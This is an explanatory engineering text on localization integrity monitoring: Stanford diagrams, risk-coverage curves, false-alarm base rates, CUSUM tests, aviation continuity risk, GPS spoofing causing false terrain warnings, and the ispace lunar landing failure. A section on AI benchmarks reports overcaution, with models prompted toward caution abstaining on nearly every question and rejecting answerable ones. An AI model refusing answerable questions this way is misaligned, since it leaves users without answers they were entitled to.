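When a system reports a protection level, engineers can compare it with the true error on a *Stanford diagram*, which Reid and colleagues and Saleh and colleagues both use for road vehicles. Each moment in a test becomes one point. The horizontal axis is the actual error and the vertical axis is the protection level. Lines at the alert limit on both axes, and a diagonal where the error equals the protection level, divide the diagram into regions. These are examples for the corridor robot, with its alert limit of 0.5 m:

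| Region | Actual error | Protection level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | The robot acts, and the bound holds |
| Misleading information | 0.45 m | 0.3 m | The bound is wrong, but the error is still tolerable |
| Hazardous misleading information | 0.8 m | 0.4 m | The robot acts on a dangerously wrong position |
| Unavailable, small error | 0.2 m | 0.7 m | The robot abstains, though its position was good enough |
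| Unavailable, large error | 0.6 m | 0.7 m | The robot abstains, and its position was unusable |
| Unavailable and misleading | 0.9 m | 0.6 m | The robot abstains, but the bound is wrong |

The misleading points matter even though they cause no immediate harm. In the example, the error is 0.45 m but the protection level is 0.3 m, so the robot's error model is wrong. On another trip, the same fault could push the error past the alert limit while the protection level stayed below it.

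Matched pairs help to interpret the points with a small error and a high protection level. Suppose the team hides the marker at 3 m and lets the robot drive on while the monitor only records its decisions. At 5 m, the protection level is 0.57 m with the marker hidden and 0.23 m with it exposed, but the actual error could be 5 cm in both runs. Judging by error alone, the team would count the abstention in the hidden-marker run as a false alarm. Comparing the two runs shows that the robot had lost information it needed, so the abstention was justified.

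*Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (2021) plotted 15,000 samples on diagrams of this type. In each direction, the protection level exceeded the error in about 99% of samples, leaving about 150 failures. In many of these failures, the protection level was already above the alert limit, so the system had correctly declared its position unsafe to use. The samples came from a single test sequence, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

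The diagram doesn't show how long an error lasts. A point in the hazardous region could come from an error that lasted a tenth of a second or ten seconds, so engineers have to check the time to alert separately.

### Risk–coverage curves

Many monitors produce a score and abstain when it passes a threshold. A *risk–coverage curve* shows what happens at every threshold by plotting the share of actions that are wrong against coverage. In the test with 1,000 scenes, one monitor might give these results:

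| Threshold | Unobservable scenes caught | False alarms | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 196 | 200 | 60% | 0.7% |
| Middle | 180 | 40 | 78% | 2.6% |
| Loose | 120 | 8 | 87% | 9.2% |
| Never abstains | 0 | 0 | 100% | 20% |

A perfect monitor would reach 80% coverage with no errors. Above 80%, the robot must act on unobservable scenes, so the risk must rise. If the task allowed only 1% of actions to be wrong, the team would need the strict threshold and would have to decide whether a robot that acts on only 60% of scenes is useful.

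Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it. This gives equal weight to every level of coverage, including levels that nobody would use. One monitor could have a smaller area than another because it does better at 20% coverage, yet do worse at 78%.

Even a single point on the curve can hide a dangerous pattern. Suppose the 20 scenes missed at the middle threshold are the only ones in the test from corridors with polished walls. The monitor would then be useless in a warehouse with polished walls, although its overall risk was 2.6%. Engineers should therefore report results by type of scene and examine the largest errors individually.

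Averages over time have the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues point out that a brief spike in position error may barely change the average but could crash a drone. If a drone's position estimate is off by 5 cm for ten minutes, except for one second when it is off by 3 m, the mean error rises only to 5.5 cm. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a robustness score based on velocity errors.

Missing results can distort an average too. In Zhao and colleagues' laser positioning competition, one team had an average error of 1.2 m and another had 3.8 m. But the first team submitted no results for four of the 12 environments, including the long corridor. The second team completed all 12 and was more accurate in all five real environments that both finished. Large errors in three simulated environments raised its average.

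### Models that must decline a question

Researchers have recently begun to test whether AI models abstain when a scene lacks the information needed to answer a question. Wu and colleagues' benchmark, AbstainEQA, tests robots that answer questions about a home from what their cameras record. It pairs 1,636 answerable questions with 1,636 that the robot should decline. For example, a user might ask who put a vase on a table when the robot saw only the vase, or what is on the white cabinet when there are several white cabinets. Such questions are common. Wu and colleagues collected 500 questions from 50 people and judged that 32.4% required abstention.

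The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on 42.8% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 91.2% for people. It declined 86% of questions about unavailable information but only 4% of those with an ambiguous reference. These results are from late 2025, and stronger models have appeared since.

AbstainEQA also shows how a summary score can mislead. When Wu and colleagues gave one robot system detailed instructions about when to abstain, its recall rose from 27.2% to 99.5% and its F1 rose from 36.8% to 66.4%, but the correctness of its responses fell from 51.8% to 23.6%. The instructions had made the system abstain on almost every question. Half the questions in the test are unanswerable, so a system that always abstained would have an F1 of 66.7%.

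In SpatialUncertain, the question stays the same while an object moves in front of the target, which is closer to the paired test in the corridor. Models choose from several answers, including "Cannot determine", and 22% of the questions about hidden objects are unanswerable. The precision, recall and accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report imply the following:

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Coverage | Answers that were wrong |
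|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 25% | 67% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 51% | 9% | 82% | 40% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | 1% | 97% | 47% |

GPT-4o abstained on the most unanswerable questions, but it also abstained on a quarter of the answerable ones. The answers it did give were wrong slightly more often than GPT-5-mini's, even though GPT-5-mini rarely abstained. When GPT-4o answered an answerable question, it was wrong about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-5-mini. The calculation with 1,000 scenes left out such mistakes by assuming that only unobservable scenes cause errors, but a real test has to count errors on observable scenes as well.

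Asking for more caution did not make the models much better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to check the evidence before answering, its accuracy rose from 8% to 30% on unanswerable questions but fell from 66% to 55% on answerable ones. Training on similar scenes worked better, raising a small open model's accuracy on held-out scenes from 69% to 95% for unanswerable questions and from 53% to 75% for answerable ones.

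How a test asks for abstention can greatly change the result. On VAD-R, He and Chen first gave models only an image and a question. Eight open models abstained on an average of 11.4% of unanswerable questions, and three closed models on 16.3%. When He and Chen instead asked whether each question was answerable, the open models identified 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and the closed models 94.9%. However, the open models also wrongly rejected about 23% of answerable questions, and the closed models about 32%.

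He and Chen found that one model's internal activity distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well even when the model went on to answer both. Training two small models to commit to answering or abstaining before they wrote anything else raised the share of correct decisions from under 60% to over 86%. Robots can also detect a problem without acting on it. The Royal Majesty's receiver marked its positions as invalid, and the autopilot steered by them anyway. The receiver would have passed a test that checked only its flag, so engineers need to record whether the vehicle stopped using the estimate.

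## How many false alarms can a system afford?

A monitor that does well in a test can still raise mostly false alarms in service, because real faults are usually much rarer than staged ones. Suppose the corridor robot's position becomes untrustworthy on 1 trip in 1,000. Its monitor detects 99% of these cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other trips. Over 100,000 trips, we would expect:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
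|---|---|---|---|
| Position untrustworthy | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Position good enough | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are correct. In general,

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

where $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ is the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ is the *base rate*, the share of trips with a fault. Perfect detection would raise the figure only to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%.

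For one estimator, 86% of the alarms from Lanegger and colleagues' drone monitor were correct, but failures made up about 8% of their labelled data. At the same detection rate (56.5%) and false-alarm rate (1.5%), fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct if failures made up 0.1% of the data.

An alarm that is right 9% of the time is still useful, since it raises the estimated chance of a fault from 0.1% to 9%. By Chow's rule, that is enough to justify a stop in an empty corridor, where the threshold was 0.1%, but not quite enough in live traffic, where it was 10%.

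### From one check to a hundred hours

At 20 trips an hour, a false-alarm rate of 1% per trip means one false alarm every five hours. Suppose the warehouse will accept only one every 100 hours. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 3.6 million checks in that time, so each check may have a false-alarm probability of only

$$\frac{1}{3{,}600{,}000} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about 3 in 10 million. If the monitor's reading follows a bell curve when nothing is wrong, the threshold has to be 5.1 standard deviations from the average. A test that fails on 5% of healthy readings, like the NIS test, would fail 180,000 times in the same period.

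This calculation assumes that the checks are independent, which they rarely are. Lanegger and colleagues' monitor runs a check every 0.1 seconds using the last second of data, so consecutive checks share 90% of their data. The cause of a false alarm can also persist, for example when a metal door reflects radio signals for as long as the robot is near it.

If a typical false alarm lasts 10 seconds, it spans 100 consecutive checks. A limit of one false alarm per 100 hours then allows 100 false positives in 3.6 million checks, so the threshold can fall to 4.2 standard deviations. Engineers who assumed the checks were independent would set the threshold higher than necessary, and the monitor would miss more faults.

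### Waiting for more evidence

A persistence time also works less well when one failed check makes the next more likely to fail. If a test fails on 5% of healthy readings and the readings are independent, requiring three failures in a row gives one false alarm every 14 minutes. If each failure is followed by another 80% of the time, the same rule gives one about every 16 seconds. To get back to 14 minutes, the rule would have to require 21 failures in a row, which takes about two seconds, and the robot travels 2 m in that time.

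A long persistence time can also make the monitor miss an intermittent fault. If a real fault causes each check to fail independently with 90% probability, the chance of a particular set of 21 checks all failing is only 11%.

A *sequential test* adds up evidence from every check, so one good reading doesn't restart the count. One common version is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Take the faulty radio fixes that drift by 2 cm a second. They shift the average innovation from zero to 4 cm, against a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 20 cm. The monitor keeps a score $C$ and updates it with each innovation $v$:

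$$C_{\text{next}} = \max\!\left(0,\; C + \frac{v}{\sigma} - 0.1\right)$$

The ratio $v/\sigma$ averages 0 when the radio is healthy and 0.2 during the drift. Subtracting 0.1 makes the score tend to fall in a healthy system and rise in a faulty one. The lower limit of zero stops a long healthy period from delaying a later alarm. If healthy innovations are independent, the approximate results are:

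| Score that triggers an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting the drift | Position error by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 10 minutes | 20 s | 0.4 m |
| 32 | 1 hour | 30 s | 0.6 m |
| 55 | 100 hours | 50 s | 1.0 m |

Across these settings, false alarms become 600 times rarer while the delay grows only two and a half times. However, the only setting that typically detects the drift within the robot's 0.5 m limit would also stop a healthy robot six times an hour.

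### Continuity risk

Aviation limits false alarms as part of *continuity risk*, the probability that a service available at the start of an operation will unexpectedly stop before the operation ends. For LPV-200 approaches, the International Civil Aviation Organization allows a continuity risk of 8 in a million in any 15 seconds. Over a 150-second approach, this comes to about 1 in 12,500.

The allowed risk of hazardous misleading information is 2 in 10 million per approach, 400 times smaller than the allowed risk of losing guidance. This makes sense because a crew that loses guidance can usually abandon the approach and climb away, while a crew that doesn't know its position is false has no reason to. Where an aircraft has no other way to navigate, losing guidance is more dangerous, so the continuity limit has to be tighter.

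The continuity limit covers every cause of lost service, so designers can allot only part of it to false alarms. For example, a satellite outage can interrupt service without any false alarm by pushing the protection level above the alert limit. In *Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM*, Joerger, Racelis and colleagues (2021) derive a receiver's alert thresholds from the continuity limit and account for such outages.

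Those thresholds also affect the protection level, because a higher threshold lets larger faults pass. For the corridor robot with three radio beacons and an allowed integrity risk of 10⁻⁸, the figures are:

| Allowed false-alarm probability | Threshold for disagreement | Protection level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 cm | 39 cm |
| 1 in 100,000 | 19 cm | 43 cm |
| 1 in 10 million | 23 cm | 47 cm |
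| 1 in a billion | 26 cm | 50 cm |

Each hundredfold cut in false alarms adds 3 to 4 cm to the protection level. At one false alarm in a billion, the level is just under the robot's 0.5 m limit. Any further cut would make the position unavailable all the time, unless the team accepted more integrity risk or added a beacon.

### Moving a threshold or adding a sensor

Moving a threshold only exchanges false alarms for missed detections. To reduce both, a monitor needs better evidence. Suppose the original monitor's score follows a bell curve of the same width on good and bad trips. The team could raise its threshold, or add a second sensor that is equally good and has independent errors, and average the two scores:

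| Monitor | False alarms on good trips | Missed faults | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| One sensor, higher threshold | 0.1% | 6% | 49% |
| One sensor, highest threshold | 0.01% | 18% | 89% |
| Two independent sensors | 0.01% | 0.2% | 91% |

The benefit depends on the two sensors' errors being independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair would miss about 5% of faults at the same false-alarm rate.

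A simpler rule would stop the robot only when both sensors raise an alarm at their original thresholds. This also gives a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, but it misses 2% of faults because the robot does not stop if either sensor fails to raise an alarm.

### False terrain warnings

Airliners carry a *terrain awareness and warning system* (TAWS), which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map and warns the crew to pull up if high ground is ahead. The position usually comes from satellites. In *spoofing*, someone broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals that make receivers calculate a false position. TAWS can then warn of mountains that are nowhere near the aircraft.

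Interference with satellite signals is now common. In *GNSS RFI* (2026), Murphy of Boeing reports that 886 Boeing aircraft recorded GPS problems on 90,532 of 305,510 flights, or about 30%, mostly between June 2024 and May 2025. About 19% of the affected flights had position errors, and most of the others lost GPS. IATA, the airlines' trade association, reports 57.1 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 28.1 in 2021, in its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). On 25 November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) listed 43 airspace regions affected in the previous week.

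False terrain warnings have made some crews climb steeply without first coordinating with air traffic control, according to EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026). The July notice adds that "pull up" warnings take priority over traffic alerts, so a crew could climb towards another aircraft without the usual alert. The 2024 version described the same climbs. Murphy says a European task force ranks these false warnings as the most severe cockpit threat from interference.

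OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and operators, gives figures from one control centre in its *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024). Controllers there filed 2,021 reports of interference in seven months, including 36 of terrain warnings and 8 of uncoordinated climbs. The true numbers are probably higher, because the centre counted only what controllers reported. OPSGROUP also describes crews who climbed after warnings at cruising altitude and lost speed rapidly, which could lead to a stall.

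Other crews have learned to distrust the warnings. According to Clausnitzer's FAA presentation, *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing* (2024), pilots can't mute a repeating warning and must either ignore it or carry out the mandatory escape manoeuvre. OPSGROUP found that false warnings had become so routine that crews were reacting late. An FAA guide also lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed responses to alerts among the possible effects of interference, according to the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026).

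Ignoring a warning can be reasonable when other evidence rules out the danger. Tong and Churchill (2024) describe an American Airlines captain who got a "pull up" warning in his Boeing 777 at 32,000 feet over Pakistan. No mountain on Earth is that high, and a pressure altimeter measures altitude without GPS. AeroInside's *Supernova B738 near Tel Aviv on Jul 27th 2025, double GPS failure* (2025) reports that the crew of a Boeing 737 freighter got "pull up" warnings at about 8,500 feet over the Mediterranean after both GPS units failed, and that the captain continued towards Tel Aviv.

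But a warning during interference can also be genuine. In December 2025, an Airbus A319 descending towards Bacău in Romania had repeated GPS faults and ended up about 4 nautical miles right of its approach path, although its navigation system indicated high accuracy. The crew were trying to get back on course when they received a terrain warning. They climbed to about 11,000 feet, asked controllers for directions and landed. BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air* gives only preliminary information, but it lists the event under "proximity to ground".

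Even a warning that is usually false can be worth obeying. Suppose only 1 in 1,000 warnings in an area is genuine, and ignoring a genuine one is 10,000 times as bad as climbing needlessly. Ignoring a warning is then, on average, about 10 times as bad as climbing, so the crew should climb. In crowded airspace or close to stalling speed, a climb could be well over 10 times as bad as this example assumes, and ignoring the warning would be the better choice. A crew has only seconds to decide, so it would be better to prevent the false warnings. Boeing is working on updates to make the terrain system more resistant to interference.

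### ispace's first lunar landing attempt

A false alarm can also remove the one measurement a vehicle needs. On 26 April 2023, the Japanese company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft on the Moon. The lander estimated its altitude with an inertial unit and checked the estimate with a laser rangefinder. As the lander crossed a crater rim, the ground dropped by about 3 km and the measured altitude rose sharply. The software classified the rangefinder as faulty and rejected its readings from then on, according to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023).

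The rangefinder's measurement was correct. When the lander's estimated altitude was zero, it was still about 5 km above the surface and had slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned for touchdown. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell. On the Moon, a fall from close to 5 km ends at about 125 m/s.

ispace's chief technology officer told SpaceNews that rejecting the readings was a precaution against a broken sensor. The precaution relied on healthy rangefinders rarely disagreeing with the estimate by so much. Suppose rangefinders fail on 1 landing in 100, and a failure always produces a large jump. If healthy ones produce such a jump on only 1 landing in 10,000, a jump means there is a 99% chance that the rangefinder has failed. But on a route over a 3 km cliff, a healthy rangefinder is also certain to produce the jump, so the chance that it has failed stays at 1%.

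ispace had changed the landing site after the main design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. A map of that terrain would have allowed the software to expect the jump. The software could also have kept testing the rejected readings. A rangefinder that jumps once and then changes smoothly, in step with the lander's speed, is probably measuring real ground. And when the estimated altitude reached zero without a touchdown, the lander had strong evidence that the estimate was wrong.

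Schiaparelli's software kept using its radar after a similar disagreement, but both landers' software had a fixed assumption about which source was at fault.

### How much testing a rare rate needs

If a failure has probability $p$ in each hour and the hours are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, engineers need this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

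$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For the corridor robot, it gives:

| Requirement | Testing needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Less than one false alarm per 100 hours | 300 hours |
| Less than 1% of faults missed | 300 faults |
| Less than one hazardous failure per 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour) | 300 million hours |

A team could test the false-alarm rate in two weeks. If faults occur on 1 trip in 1,000, observing 300 faults would take 300,000 trips, or 15,000 hours. To confirm the rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 robots would have to run day and night for 34 years, and a single failure in that time would increase the required operating time to about 474 million hours across the fleet. The calculation assumes that neither the software nor the conditions change, so strictly speaking, the test would have to restart after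 each update to the estimator.

### What simulation and component tests can replace

Simulation can save time by skipping the hours when nothing goes wrong. In the four-beacon example, a faulty beacon had about a 2 in 10,000 chance of passing the test and pushing the error past the bound. Engineers can simulate a fault in every run, so about 15,000 runs without such a failure would support that figure. They then multiply this probability by the fault rate, which they measure on real beacons. The result is valid only if the simulated faults resemble real ones. ispace's simulations, for example, left out the cliff that mattered.

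Engineers can also run the protection-level software at a looser risk setting, such as 1 in 1,000, where 100,000 simulated cases should produce no more than about 100 failures. This test can reveal a mistake in the formula or the code, but it provides little evidence about whether real errors have heavier tails than the model at a risk of 10⁻⁸.

A component argument divides the requirement between parts of the system. If an estimator fails once in 10,000 hours and its monitor misses 1 failure in 10,000, the combined rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour. Engineers could support the two figures with 30,000 hours of driving and 30,000 staged faults, instead of 300 million hours of driving. But an input shared by the estimator and the monitor, such as a clock, could make the true rate much higher. The staged faults would reveal this only if they included a failure of that input.
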